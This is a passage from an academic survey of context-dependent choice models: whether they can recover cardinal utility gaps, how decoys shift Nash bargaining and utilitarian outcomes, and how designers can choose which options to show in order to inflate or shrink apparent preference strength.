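Neural set models take in all the options together and learn how they affect one another, but they usually don't separate the influence of single options from that of pairs and larger groups. The DeepHalo model of Zhang and colleagues does separate them. Each layer of the network averages information over the options shown and uses it to adjust each option's representation. In the basic design, one layer captures the effects of single other options, a second adds the joint effects of pairs, and so on. An analyst can therefore choose how many terms of Seshadri and colleagues' expansion to keep, and can apply those terms to new options using the options' attributes.

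Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the simpler terms account for most of the improvement in fit. On the two San Francisco travel datasets and a set of hotel bookings, a model equivalent to the CDM achieved 70 to 93 per cent of DeepHalo's improvement over the logit model on held-out choices. A network limited to single options and pairs fitted the shopping trips almost exactly as well as one with no limit.

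Comparing a context-dependent model only with the plain logit model can exaggerate how much context matters. On 81,086 journeys in London, the average held-out score (lower is better) fell from 0.864 with the logit model to 0.643 with DeepHalo. But a neural random utility model, which lets tastes vary in complex ways but has no context effects, reached 0.683. About four fifths of the improvement therefore didn't require letting the other options affect an option's utility.

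## Whether these models recover stable cardinal values

A context-dependent model can predict choices well without measuring how much a person values each option. For its intrinsic values to be cardinal, the gaps between them must be meaningful whatever else was on display. But many different sets of intrinsic values may fit the recorded choices equally well. Even if only one set fits, its gaps may depend on an arbitrary decision by the analyst. Gaps that avoid both problems could still be wrong if the model misdescribes how people choose.

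### What the choices determine

A dataset identifies a model if only one setting of the parameters produces the choice probabilities in that dataset. Under the logit model, one choice set is enough, as in the earlier example where a person chooses a, b and c with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Under the CDM, in which each option raises or lowers every other option's utility, these shares are compatible with any pairwise probabilities. In one solution from Seshadri and colleagues, b and c each raise a's utility by 0.69, a raises each of theirs by 2.78, and they lower each other's by 3.48. When all three appear together, a has a utility of 1.39 and the others have −0.69, which gives the right shares. When only a and b appear, a's utility is 2.09 lower than b's. Collecting more choices with all three options shown would not rule this solution out.

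Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of a single size never identify the CDM. Suppose every set has three options. A model could give x an intrinsic value of 1 and have each of the other two options lower its utility by 0.2, or give x an intrinsic value of −1 and have each of the others raise its utility by 0.8. Both versions give x a utility of 0.6, so an analyst with only sets of three can't tell them apart, even though x would have a utility of 0.8 in a pair under the first version and −0.2 under the second. The analyst can make similar trades for all the options at once, so choices from sets of one size are compatible with any intrinsic values.

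The pairwise comparisons that annotators usually make can't identify the CDM, however many a developer collects, because the choice sets are all the same size.

An analyst can still get a single answer by regularizing, which means penalizing large parameters so that the fitted model uses the smallest pushes that match the data. Seshadri and colleagues needed this for the photograph data, where every set had three options. When the data contain only pairs, the penalty makes the push of y on x equal to half the gap between x and y. This can create context effects that aren't in the data. Suppose someone's choices satisfy IIA exactly and she picks x over y 70 per cent of the time, so the gap is 0.85 in every set. A CDM fitted this way to her pairwise choices predicts a gap of 1.27 in any set of three and 4.24 in any set of ten.

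Using sets of different sizes can solve the problem. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from all sets of two different sizes identify the CDM, as long as at least one size is neither two nor the total number of options. With ten options, the 165 pairs and triples would be enough, whereas the general model, which has a separate utility for every option in every set, would need all 1,013 sets. The CDM may need fewer than 165. To check a particular design, an analyst can write the log choice ratios in each set as sums of pushes and see whether the equations have a unique solution, apart from a constant added to every push. This requires only a list of the sets, so it can be done before collecting any choices. Once a design identifies the CDM, doubling the number of choices halves Seshadri and colleagues' upper bound on the expected squared error.

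The linear context logit, in which the average attributes of the options shown change the attribute weights, can be easier to identify because it ties the options together through their attributes. Tomlinson and Benson show that, with two attributes, identification requires at least three choice sets whose average attributes do not lie on a straight line. Three such sets are enough if each also contains three options that do not lie on a line. Small studies can fall short. For the beers in the classic decoy experiment, the original pair, the set with the decoy and the set with the extreme beer provide at most five independent choice ratios, but the model has six parameters. Larger datasets usually meet the identification condition if no attribute is redundant.

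### Intrinsic value depends on a convention

Even exact choice probabilities for every set don't determine the right way to weight the sets when averaging the gap between two options. Suppose options x and y tie when they appear alone, and x leads by 0.7 when z appears too. The average gap is 0.35 if the pair and the triple count equally, 0.07 if the pair has nine tenths of the weight, and 0.63 if the triple has nine tenths.

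The CDM's intrinsic values rest on a different convention. Seshadri and colleagues require them to sum to zero over all n options under study, and require the effects of each option on the others to sum to zero too. It follows that

v(z) = −(1/(n − 1)) Σ p(x,z), where the sum runs over every option x except z.

Here p(x,z) is again the push of z on x, with a constant added to all the pushes so that they sum to zero. An option's intrinsic value is therefore the negative of its average push on the other options.

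Suppose x and y also do equally well against z in pairs. Since z's push on x is 0.7 higher than its push on y, x's push on z must be 0.7 higher than y's. The pushes of x and y on each other are equal because they tie. The average push of x on the other two options is therefore 0.35 higher than that of y, and its intrinsic value is 0.35 lower. The model ranks x below y even though people choose x at least as often as y in every set that contains both.

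The intrinsic gap also depends on which options are studied, as the table shows. Option w has no effect on the gap between x and y, while option m changes it in the opposite direction from z. In pairwise comparisons, x and y do equally well against each of these options.

| Options under study | Intrinsic gap between x and y |
|---|---|
| x and y | 0 |
| x, y and z | −0.35 |
| x, y, z and w | −0.23 |
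| x, y, z and m | 0 |

Switching from one row to another does not change the predicted choices from sets that appear in both, but it can change the ratio of one gap to another, which a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit cannot do. An analyst could avoid this problem by defining the intrinsic gap as the gap when only the two options are shown, but would then need a reason to prefer that set to others.

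In the linear context logit, the basic weights apply when every attribute averages zero across the set, so they depend on where the analyst puts zero. In Tomlinson and Benson's restaurant example, zero is the average price of the restaurants, and the basic weights put the burger restaurant ahead of the steakhouse by 2. Moving zero would change this gap without changing the choices the model predicts. With zero one point lower, at the burger restaurant's price, the burger restaurant would be ahead by 6, and with zero one point higher, at the steakhouse's price, it would be behind by 2.

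When the data contain only pairs, this model also can't separate context effects from a fixed value that rises more slowly as quality increases. Suppose quality is the only attribute, its basic weight is 1, and each extra point of average quality lowers the weight by 0.1. For options with qualities of 6 and 4, the average is 5, so the weight is 0.5 and the gap is 1. Suppose someone else values a quality of q at q − 0.05q², whatever else is on display. Her values for the two options are 4.2 and 3.2, so the gap is again 1, and the two accounts give the same gap for every other pair too. Yet the basic weight implies an intrinsic gap of 2, twice the gap between her fixed values. Sets of three would separate the accounts, because a third option would change the gap only in the first.

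As in the logit model, noise also leaves the scale of utility undetermined, so ratios between gaps are meaningful only if the noise is the same in every set. In the sightseeing example, the estimated gap between Paris and London fell from 0.85 to 0.41 when a second London trip joined the list. People may have valued the trips differently, or the longer list may have made their choices about twice as noisy. Extra noise can explain a gap that only shrinks, but not a tie that becomes a lead of 0.7.

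De Peuter and colleagues include noise explicitly in CRCS, their neural-network version of the noisy-comparison theory. But multiplying all the utilities by the same number makes no difference to the model, so they fix the overall size of the attribute weights. The weights then show how a person trades price against quality, but not how much she cares about the choice as a whole. De Peuter and colleagues also assume that utility is linear in each attribute, so an improvement from 50 to 60 points of quality is worth exactly as much as one from 80 to 90. The relative size of such gaps therefore comes from the assumption rather than from the choices.

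### Agreement with separate rankings

The most direct check on fitted values comes from the study in which people judged which of two voting districts was more compact. The original researchers had also asked small groups to rank six sets of districts. De Peuter and colleagues fitted each model to all the pairwise choices, ranked the districts by the fitted weights, and compared the result with the groups' rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The LC-CRCS model combines CRCS with the linear context logit.

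| Model | Tau without regularization | Tau with regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.16 | – |
| Salient features | 0.22 | – |
| Linear context logit | −0.36 | 0.29 |
| CRCS | −0.17 | 0.62 |
| LC-CRCS | −0.04 | 0.53 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.62 means the two rankings agree on 81 per cent of pairs, compared with 58 per cent for the logit model. This large improvement suggests that modelling context effects can bring fitted values closer to a separate measure of people's judgements.

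But the improvement depends heavily on regularization. Without it, the linear context logit, CRCS and LC-CRCS all ordered more pairs against the groups' rankings than with them. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that participants had different ideas of compactness, which would show up as context effects in a model with a single set of weights. They therefore used a prior, an assumption about which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data, so that CRCS would model the disagreement as noise in people's estimates of utility. The prior held this noise close to 25, far above the typical differences in utility between districts. The networks' training examples appear to have rarely included noise above about 6, so the model may have been operating outside the range it had learned.

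De Peuter and colleagues tuned the regularization on one of the six rankings and then included that ranking in the evaluation. They report that CRCS and LC-CRCS beat the other models (p < 0.001, Wilcoxon test across the six sets of districts). With six paired results, that test can't give a p-value below about 0.016, so the calculation presumably counted repeated fits to the same choices as separate observations. The advantage may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the p-value suggests.

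The rankings also can't be used to test whether the gaps are the right size. A model that places three districts at 1, 2 and 3 would have the same tau as one that places them at 1, 2 and 10, even though the second gap is equal to the first in one model and eight times as large in the other.

Better prediction did not reliably bring better agreement with the rankings. LC-CRCS predicted held-out district choices better than CRCS but agreed slightly less with the rankings, although the difference in agreement was not statistically significant. The contrast is sharper for the unregularized linear context logit. It predicted the choices better than the plain logit model, but its weights tended to put the districts in the opposite order to the groups. This may be because ideas of compactness differed, or because people saw the districts in pairs, where a fixed but nonlinear value function can look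 like a context effect in the model.

### Predicted choices and simulated choosers

CRCS and LC-CRCS also did best in the simulated interviews about houses, which is useful for predicting choices from few questions. But the choices they predicted, each from a set of three houses, came from the same study as the answers they learned from. The test therefore doesn't show whether the fitted values would hold in another setting or whether the gaps between them were correct.

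The same data would allow a better check. People were asked to rank the houses by value for money, defined as their own estimate of a house's rent minus the rent asked. A fitted model should therefore have equal and opposite weights on the two amounts. An analyst could test whether it does, and whether this still holds when the model is fitted only to sets with decoys on one side. De Peuter and colleagues instead compare the models on how well they predict choices.

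They also tested whether CRCS could recover known parameters. Simulated designers chose among car structures that differed on three objectives, or among drainage networks that differed on six. Over 300 runs of each, the error in the inferred weights fell quickly, and the algorithm made good recommendations after about ten questions. But the simulated designers chose according to the same model that the algorithm used to interpret their choices. The results therefore show that the fitting procedure works if CRCS is correct, not that it recovers the values of people who choose in some other way. Seshadri and colleagues' simulations have the same limit, because they fitted the CDM to choices that a CDM had generated and measured how quickly the estimates improved.

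A harder simulation would generate choices from one theory of context effects and fit them with a model based on another. For example, choosers with known utilities might make more errors when their attention shifts between options, while the fitted model has noisy comparisons instead. If the estimated gaps stayed close to the true ones, an analyst could rely on them without knowing exactly why context effects occur.

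### What a theory of the chooser can add

Someone who favours theory-based models can accept that choices alone don't determine values but argue that a good theory supplies the missing information. If a person has a definite utility for each option, as Howes and colleagues assume, the gap that matters is the difference between those utilities. That difference does not depend on how an analyst weights pairs and triples or which options are under study, because the theory explains how the same utilities produce different choices from different sets.

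With this reply, the estimated values are only as reliable as the theory. Suppose again that x and y tie as a pair and x leads by 0.7 when z is present. Three accounts fit both results. If z is a decoy for x, the noisy-comparison theory can explain the lead as misleading evidence about two equally valuable options. But if z draws attention to an advantage of x that people had overlooked, the triple may be a better guide to what they value. And if people form preferences only as they choose, there is no fixed gap to recover.

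Independent evidence about how precisely a person judges options could help test these models. Howes and colleagues describe research in which people reached for a target beside a penalty area. The best aiming point depended on how widely each person's movements scattered, so once researchers knew the scatter, they could predict where the person should aim without fitting the model to where she did aim. A study of preferences could similarly measure how accurately someone compares prices or ratings before using her choices to estimate utilities. Researchers would then test the theory with the noise they had measured, rather than with whatever noise made it fit best.

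Economists face the same problem when they judge which policy is better for people whose choices conflict. In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, Manzini and Mariotti (2014) argue for basing such judgements on a model of how people choose, but acknowledge that this approach has its own problems.

### Accepting only what every context supports

Bernheim and Rangel (2008) do not rely on hidden utilities in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. They argue that a utility function fitted to choices only restates those choices, so it can't determine what is better for someone whose choices conflict. In their framework, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if, roughly, she never chooses y when x is available. They prove that this relation has no cycles, and that no other criterion ranks more options without sometimes contradicting a choice.

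Under this criterion, a shopper who never buys the decoy when the target is available unambiguously chooses the target over the decoy. If she buys the target from some sets that contain both the target and the competitor, and the competitor from others, the criterion leaves the two unranked. Bernheim and Rangel also allow for features of a choice other than the available options, such as its timing or the default option. If someone picks x over y on the day itself but y over x the day before, the criterion also leaves x and y unranked, because her choices don't show which decision is the better guide.

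An analyst can get a more complete ranking by excluding some choices, such as those in which the presentation confused or manipulated the person. But the analyst needs a reason to exclude them other than that they conflict with other choices. Bernheim and Rangel show that if departures from ordinary rational choice are small, ignoring them gives roughly the right criterion.

Taken literally, the criterion is very strict when people choose inconsistently. Someone who picks x over y in 99 of 100 trials has still chosen y once, so the criterion may leave the two unranked. An analyst could relax it by requiring only that x be chosen more often than y in every set. In Simonson's beer experiment, the preference for the $2.80 beer would meet this weaker requirement, although its estimated strength ranged from 0.25 to 1.40.

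Neither version yields cardinal values. An analyst doesn't need them if one option wins in every context and the only question is which is better. But weighing one person's gain against another's loss requires quantities that a partial ranking doesn't provide. Bernheim later wrote that he no longer agreed with all his earlier positions, but he still regards the framework, with different grounding, as a possible foundation for a unified approach.

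### A test of cardinal recovery

To show that a model recovers cardinal values, researchers would have to fit it to some choice sets and then use it to predict trade-offs measured in another way. Suppose a model fitted to one person's choices places three holidays at 3, 2 and 0. The middle holiday is two thirds of the way from the worst to the best, whatever zero and unit the researchers use. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, she should be indifferent between the middle holiday for certain and a gamble that gives her the best holiday with a two in three chance and otherwise the worst. If she is indifferent only when the chance of the best holiday is 80 per cent, the model has the right order but the wrong gaps, at least by this measure.

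The researchers should fit each model separately to two collections of choice sets, one with decoys that favour the middle holiday and another with decoys that favour the best one. A plain logit model might place the middle holiday 80 per cent of the way up the utility scale in the first case and 55 per cent in the second. If a context-dependent model recovers a stable value, its two fits should give nearly the same figure, and that figure should match the one from the gambles. The comparison with the gambles is needed because both fits could share the same mistaken convention.

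Gambles are an imperfect measure of utility gaps because a person's answers may reflect her attitude to risk or depend on the other prizes she has recently seen. The researchers could add a second measure, such as how much cash she would accept in place of each holiday. If the two measures imply different gaps, no single set of values can match both. Measures of well-being might not resolve the conflict. Bernheim argues that inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both face serious conceptual difficulties.

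An experiment with known values would avoid part of this problem. In the earlier QR code example, where each black square was worth one euro, three codes had 232, 242 and 248 squares, so the gap between the top two should be 0.6 times the gap between the lower two. Researchers could add codes that resemble one of the three but plainly have fewer squares, and test whether a model recovers this ratio from people's choices. If it failed, it would be hard to trust the model for options whose values are not fixed and known. Success would not show that people have equally stable values for holidays.

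Such tests would need a lot of data. If someone splits 100 choices 70 to 30, the estimated gap of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.22, and a ratio of two such gaps is even less certain. With 1,000 choices, the standard error falls to 0.07, but nobody can choose between the same two holidays 1,000 times without remembering earlier answers. Researchers would probably have to combine choices among many similar options. They would then need to separately check the assumed link between attributes and value, because an error in it would change the estimated gaps even if the model handled every context effect correctly.

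## What a shifted gap does to a bargain or a weighted sum

Errors in estimated utility gaps matter most when an analyst uses the gaps to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Two standard rules for this are the Nash bargaining solution and the utilitarian sum. If a context effect changes one person's estimated gaps, either rule can lead to a different outcome for everyone, but the two rules are vulnerable to different kinds of error.

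### The product and the sum

Suppose two people want to share an office. They can agree on office X or office Y, or make no deal and keep working from home. An analyst measures each person's gain from an office as the utility gap between that office and no deal. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement x with the largest product of gains,

(u₁(x) − u₁(d)) × (u₂(x) − u₂(d)),

where d is the outcome if they fail to agree. The utilitarian sum ranks agreements by u₁(x) + u₂(x), or by a weighted version in which some people's utilities count for more.

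Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived the product from general conditions on a fair agreement between equally skilled bargainers. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, lists four axioms:

- Pareto optimality: no other available agreement is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: if the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
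- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of one person's utility doesn't change the agreement.
- Contraction independence, Nash's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing other possible agreements doesn't change the outcome.

Nash also assumes that people can draw lots between agreements. His proof starts by choosing units so that the agreement with the largest product of gains gives each person a gain of 1. No available agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, drawing lots between it and the first agreement, with a small enough chance of picking it, would give a product above 1. All the available agreements therefore fit inside a symmetrical set in which gains add up to at most 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality make a gain of 1 each the solution for that larger set, and contraction independence makes it the solution for the original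 set too.

John Harsanyi made the best-known argument for the sum. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) explains that he considered a planner who, like each individual, has consistent preferences over lotteries. If the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, the planner must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

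### Stretching one gap and stretching them all

In the first row of the table, person 1 gains 2.0 from X and 1.0 from Y. In every row, person 2 gains 0.8 from X and 2.0 from Y.

| Change to person 1's values | Her gains from X and Y | Product for X and Y | Sum for X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 and 1.0 | 1.6 and **2.0** | 2.8 and **3.0** |
| A decoy adds 0.7 to X | 2.7 and 1.0 | **2.16** and 2.0 | **3.5** and 3.0 |
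| All her values double | 4.0 and 2.0 | 3.2 and **4.0** | **4.8** and 4.0 |
| No deal becomes 0.4 better | 1.6 and 0.6 | **1.28** and 1.2 | 2.4 and **2.6** |

Y wins under both rules at first. Then person 1 sees a third office, which is like X but slightly worse and which neither person wants. Person 1 now chooses X over no deal 94 per cent of the time instead of 88. As a result, X wins under both rules, and person 2's gain falls from 2.0 to 0.8.

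If person 1 had more time to think and chose less noisily, all her values could double. This would not change the Nash result, because both products would double, but it would make X win the sum, just as doubling her weight would. Nash bargaining is therefore unaffected when all of one person's values grow by the same factor, but a decoy that widens only one gap can change its result.

Contraction independence applies only if people's values stay the same when an option is removed. If removing the decoy changes how person 1 values X, the agreement can move from X to Y without violating the axiom.

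The last row shows the opposite weakness. Suppose adding a worse way of working alone to person 1's list makes working from home look better to her. Her gains from X and Y both fall by the same amount, so the difference between the two sums stays the same. But her gain from Y falls by a larger proportion than her gain from X, so X now has the larger product.

The decoy has to add more than 0.2 to change which option wins under the sum, and more than 0.5 to change which wins under the product. Experiments with many choices per person typically find shifts of 0.05 to 0.4, which could change the sum's winner here but not the product's. The largest shifts in the founding decoy experiments would change both. With other starting values, the product's winner could be easier to change than the sum's.

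If the two people can draw lots, as Nash assumes, the decoy changes the bargain more gradually. Without the decoy, the product is largest when X has a 33 per cent chance and Y has the rest. The decoy raises X's chance to 54 per cent, while doubling all of person 1's values leaves it at 33 per cent.

### Rescaling each person's values from 0 to 1

To avoid arbitrary units, relative utilitarianism rescales each person's values so that her worst option scores 0 and her best scores 1, then adds the scores. A move from worst to best therefore counts equally for everyone, and doubling all of one person's values does not change the totals.

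In the original example, both people value having no deal at 0. Person 1's scores are 1 for X and 0.5 for Y, and person 2's are 0.4 and 1, so Y wins by 1.5 to 1.4. Suppose the list also includes office Z, which person 1 values at 1 and person 2 at −2 because of a long commute. Person 2's values now run from −2 to 2, so her score for X rises to 0.7 while her score for Y stays at 1. X now wins by 1.7 to 1.5. Z scores only 0.5, and it would also come last if the analyst added the original values.

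Adding Z reverses the result because it makes the differences between person 2's other options count for less. Her preference for Y over X counted for 0.6 before Z appeared and counts for 0.3 afterwards, while person 1's opposite preference counts for 0.5 throughout. Neither person's valuation of X or Y changes. The reversal happens because the rule itself depends on the options, so a model that removed every context effect from people's choices would not prevent it.

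Rescaling doesn't protect against ordinary decoys either. If a decoy adds 0.7 to person 1's value for X, and Z is not on the list, X wins 1.40 to 1.37. When two people disagree about which of two options is better and both rank no deal last, the rescaled sum and the product of gains always have the same winner.

Supporters of relative utilitarianism argue that some dependence on other options is unavoidable. Dhillon and Mertens (*Relative Utilitarianism*, 1999) quote an argument that any judgment about whose preference between two options is stronger must rest on how each person compares those options with other options. They prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's axioms for combining people's rankings. They describe the main change to the axioms as letting society's ranking respond to the intensity of people's preferences.

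Their theory assumes a set of alternatives broad enough to include the best and worst that each person could face. If an analyst fixes such a set in advance, adding Z to a shortlist cannot change the result. But the analyst then has to decide how bad an office can be and still belong in the set, and that decision affects how much each person's preference between X and Y counts. Börgers and Choo derive the same rule using an axiom that treats an option as redundant only if everyone regards it as equivalent to some lottery over the others. Z is not redundant in this sense, because person 2 likes it less than anything else on the list.

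Arrow called this kind of rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because options that are worse for everyone can change the result. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, propose rescaling each person's values only over the Pareto frontier, the options and lotteries where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Z then has no effect, because both people prefer X to it.

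The drawback of this solution is that it can ignore preference strength when there are few good options. In the office example, the frontier contains only X, Y and lotteries between them. Person 1 scores X at 1 and Y at 0, person 2 does the reverse, and the offices tie however strong either preference is. That is also the only reason a decoy can't bias the comparison. With more options, the result again depends on which ones are listed. Adding an office that person 1 values at 2.5 and person 2 at −2 extends the frontier and breaks the tie, even though the new office doesn't win. X then scores 1.37, while Y and the new office each score 1.

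### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a bargaining rule that gives each person the same fraction of their own largest possible gain, counting only agreements that leave neither person worse off than no deal. As Kıbrıs explains, the motivation was a dispute over whether the other possible agreements are irrelevant. The rule replaces contraction independence with a monotonicity axiom. Under this axiom, if new agreements let person 2 gain more at every level of gain for person 1, without changing the most that person 1 could gain, person 2 must not end up with less.

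If the two people can draw lots between offices, this solution gives X a 45 per cent chance in the original example, and each person gets 73 per cent of her largest possible gain. The decoy that adds 0.7 to person 1's value for X raises X's chance to 51 per cent, a smaller change than in the Nash solution. Like the Nash solution, this solution doesn't change when all of one person's values double.

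But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can also change when nobody's values do. Suppose the two people could also agree on an office that person 1 values at 2.4 and that person 2 finds no better than no deal. The Nash solution still gives X a 33 per cent chance, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution raises X's chance from 45 to 57 per cent because person 1's best possible outcome is now better. In a 1977 result that Gonczarowski and Segev describe, Alvin Roth used an axiom under which other options can affect this solution only by changing the outcome of disagreement or the best outcome for each person.

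### The objection from lottery-based utility

Nash's theory requires utilities derived from choices between lotteries, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. Estimated utility gaps come from choice frequencies instead, and the two measures need not agree. Person 1's gains of 2.0 from X and 1.0 from Y place Y halfway between no deal and X. If these were the utilities Nash's theory requires, she would be indifferent between Y for certain and an even chance of X or no deal. If she is instead indifferent between Y and a 30 per cent chance of X, Y is worth only 0.6 on a scale where X is worth 2.0. X then has the larger product of gains, 1.6 against 1.2 for Y, even without a decoy.

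Choice frequencies also give poor estimates of the utility gaps used to analyze bargaining. People usually bargain because they clearly prefer several agreements to no deal, and gaps estimated from near-certain choices are unreliable. An analyst could instead add up smaller gaps between intermediate options, but this assumes that gaps add up as the logit model requires.

One reply is that Nash himself accepted approximations. He wrote that the amount of money a person finds as desirable as a good will often serve as the good's utility, if the utility of money is roughly linear over the sums involved. An analyst could similarly use utility gaps where they roughly match a person's choices between gambles, as in the test with three holidays described earlier. The Nash solution also depends only on the ratios between each person's own gains, and the overall noise in a person's choices cancels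 out of these ratios if it is the same for every comparison.

The objection has less force against the utilitarian sum. Börgers and Choo distinguish theories in which utilities represent only preferences over lotteries from theories in which they can also reflect preference strength. Some critics doubt that Harsanyi's theorem is about utilitarianism, because its utilities represent only preferences. Utility gaps could suit theories of the second kind if they measure strength, but a sum also needs a common unit for different people, which choice frequencies don't provide.

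*Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) bases bargaining theory on just-noticeable differences, the smallest differences in utility that a person can detect, rather than on lotteries. These differences seem closer to what choice frequencies measure, since people choose inconsistently when they can barely tell which option is better. For some bargainers, this approach gives different results from Nash's.

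Switching to lottery-based utilities would not remove context effects, since decoys also change choices between gambles, and the sums people have recently seen can make them appear more averse to risk. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff t between 0 and 1 that the country will charge on imports from the Union. If their gains are 1 − t and t, the Nash solution is a tariff of 1/2, and doubling the Union's gains doesn't change it. If the country is more risk-averse and its gain is the square root of t, the tariff falls to 1/3. The country would therefore get a worse deal if the gambles an analyst used to measure its negotiators' utility made them appear more risk-averse.

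## How the choice of options can manufacture an intensity, and how to detect it

Anyone who decides which options people see together can change how strong a preference appears without changing what people want or altering the record of their choices. A designer can treat this as an optimization problem and search for options to add that make a preference look as strong or as weak as she wants.

### Adding options to widen one gap

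Suppose a council consults residents about an empty site, and officials have fitted a context-dependent random utility model (CDM) to earlier consultations. In that model, an option's utility is the sum of the pushes it receives from the other options shown. Subtracting the utility of a car park, y, from that of a park, x, gives their gap in a choice set C:

U(x) − U(y) = p(x,y) − p(y,x) + Σ ( p(x,z) − p(y,z) ), where the sum runs over every other option z in C.

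The part before the sum is the gap when residents see only the park and the car park. Each further option changes the gap by its net push, which is its push on the park minus its push on the car park. Net pushes add up, so an official can make the preference for the park look as strong as possible by adding every option with a positive net push and leaving out the rest. With twenty candidate options, she only has to check the sign of each one's net push instead of comparing more than a million combinations.

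Suppose residents choose the park over the car park 70 per cent of the time when they see only those two. A smaller park has a net push of 0.5 because it acts as a decoy for the park. A second car park has a net push of 0.3 because it takes choices from the first. A playground has a net push of −0.2 because it takes choices from the park.

| Options added | Gap in favour of the park | Park's share of choices between the original two |
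|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 70% |
| Smaller park and second car park | 1.65 | 84% |
| Playground | 0.65 | 66% |
| All three | 1.45 | 81% |

The best additions for the park raise the gap by 0.8, which multiplies the odds of choosing it over the car park by exp(0.8), or 2.2. An official who favoured the car park would add only the playground. Both officials could truthfully report what residents chose, but one would estimate a preference about 2.5 times as strong as the other did.

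This calculation may exaggerate what an official can achieve. If residents ignore a second decoy, the shifts won't add up as they do in the CDM. Picking options by their estimated effects also favors options whose effects were overestimated. Suppose none of ten candidate options has any real effect, and each estimated net push has a standard error of 0.2. An official who added every option that seemed to help would, on average, expect the gap to rise by about 0.8, but the gap wouldn't change.

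### Promotion, agreement and disagreement

Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions*, extend the problem to several people who start with the same options. The designer can add options from a pool and has one of three aims. Promotion means making one original option the favourite of as many people as possible, where a person's favourite is the original option she is most likely to choose. Agreement means making people's probabilities of choosing the original options as similar as possible, and disagreement means making them as different as possible. The measure of disagreement is

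D(Z) = Σ | P(x|C ∪ Z, a) − P(x|C ∪ Z, b) |,

where C contains the original options, Z contains the added ones, and the sum runs over every pair of people a and b and every option x in C.

Under the CDM all three problems are NP-hard, which means that every known method for solving all cases can take a time that grows explosively with the size of the pool. Promotion is hard even with one person if there are three original options. Suppose the target has a utility of 1 and its rivals have utilities of 10 and −10. Each candidate raises the target's utility by some whole number, raises the weaker rival's by twice as much and leaves the stronger rival's unchanged. If the increases to the target's utility total 9, the target only ties with the stronger rival. If they total 11, it ties with the weaker one. The target beats both rivals only if the total is exactly 10, and finding numbers in a long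 list that add up to a given total is a well-known hard problem.

The same difficulty arises with two people and only two original options, because an addition that wins over one person may lose the other. But promotion becomes easy again if each addition shifts the two options in the same way for everyone. Every addition then helps the target with everyone or with no one, so the designer can again check the sign of each addition's effect. A similar shortcut works in the nested logit model, in which people choose a category and then an option within it. If everyone uses the same categories, the designer can promote the target by adding options that compete with its rivals and leaving out those that compete with the target.

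Agreement and disagreement remain hard under these restrictions, even in the plain logit model with only two people who value every addition equally, because a designer can add too much as well as too little. In that model, an option's share is its weight, exp(u), divided by the total weight of the options shown. Suppose the only original option is the park, with a weight of 2 for Priya and 0.5 for Tom. With nothing else on the list, both choose it every time. If officials add options with a total weight of 1, Priya chooses the park two thirds of the time and Tom one third, a difference of about 33 points. If the added weight is 0.1 or 10, the difference is only about 12 points. Officials who want the largest difference must therefore find additions whose weights total exactly 1.

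### Changing a score when IIA holds

The logit model satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so no addition can change anyone's utility gap between two original options. Promotion is therefore impossible in that model, but a designer can still manipulate any score built on differences between choice probabilities. For one person, the park's lead over the car park is

P(x|C) − P(y|C) = (exp(u(x)) − exp(u(y))) / Σ exp(u(z)), where the sum runs over every option z in C.

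Adding an option enlarges the denominator, which shrinks the lead. The lead shrinks more for some people than for others, so the added option can change the result of a comparison.

Suppose Priya chooses the park over the car park 70 per cent of the time, and Tom chooses the car park over the park 80 per cent of the time. If officials measure preference strength by the gap in percentage points, Tom's preference is stronger, at 60 points to Priya's 40. Officials then add a sports hall, which Priya almost never chooses but Tom chooses half the time. Tom now chooses the car park 40 per cent of the time and the park 10 per cent, so his gap falls to 30 points. Priya's gap is still about 40 points, so her preference now appears stronger. Both satisfy IIA, so their utility gaps haven't changed: Priya's is still 0.85 in favour of the park, and Tom's is still 1.39 in favour of the car park.

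Tomlinson and Benson's measure of disagreement has the same weakness. If officials add an option that Priya and Tom each choose 90 per cent of the time, their measured disagreement falls from 1.0 to 0.1, although they disagree about the park and the car park as strongly as before. Something similar may have happened when Tomlinson and Benson looked for options that would reduce disagreement between city and suburban commuters over driving alone and public transport. With a fitted CDM, the best additions were cycling and walking, which reduced both groups' use of both original options.

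Using utility gaps instead of percentage points would prevent this kind of manipulation, but not the kind that works through context effects.

### Results on real choice data

Tomlinson and Benson's algorithm for these problems treats sets of added options as interchangeable if their total weights are nearly the same for each person, and keeps one set from each interchangeable group. Under the logit model, it can get as close to the best possible agreement as the designer likes. Its running time grows manageably with the number of options but exponentially with the number of people. Under the CDM, this guarantee of closeness holds only if the added options don't affect one another.

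They compared their algorithm with a greedy method, which keeps adding whichever option helps most until none does. Their data covered 5,029 commuting trips, 97,009 insurance purchases and 90,493 online shopping sessions. They divided each dataset into two groups and treated each group as one person. The commuting data had only six options, so they could also check every combination. Their algorithm always found the best combination, while the greedy method sometimes missed it. However, at the precision they set, their algorithm effectively checked every combination too. On the insurance and shopping data, their algorithm did better on average than the greedy method, both when the goal was agreement and when it was disagreement.

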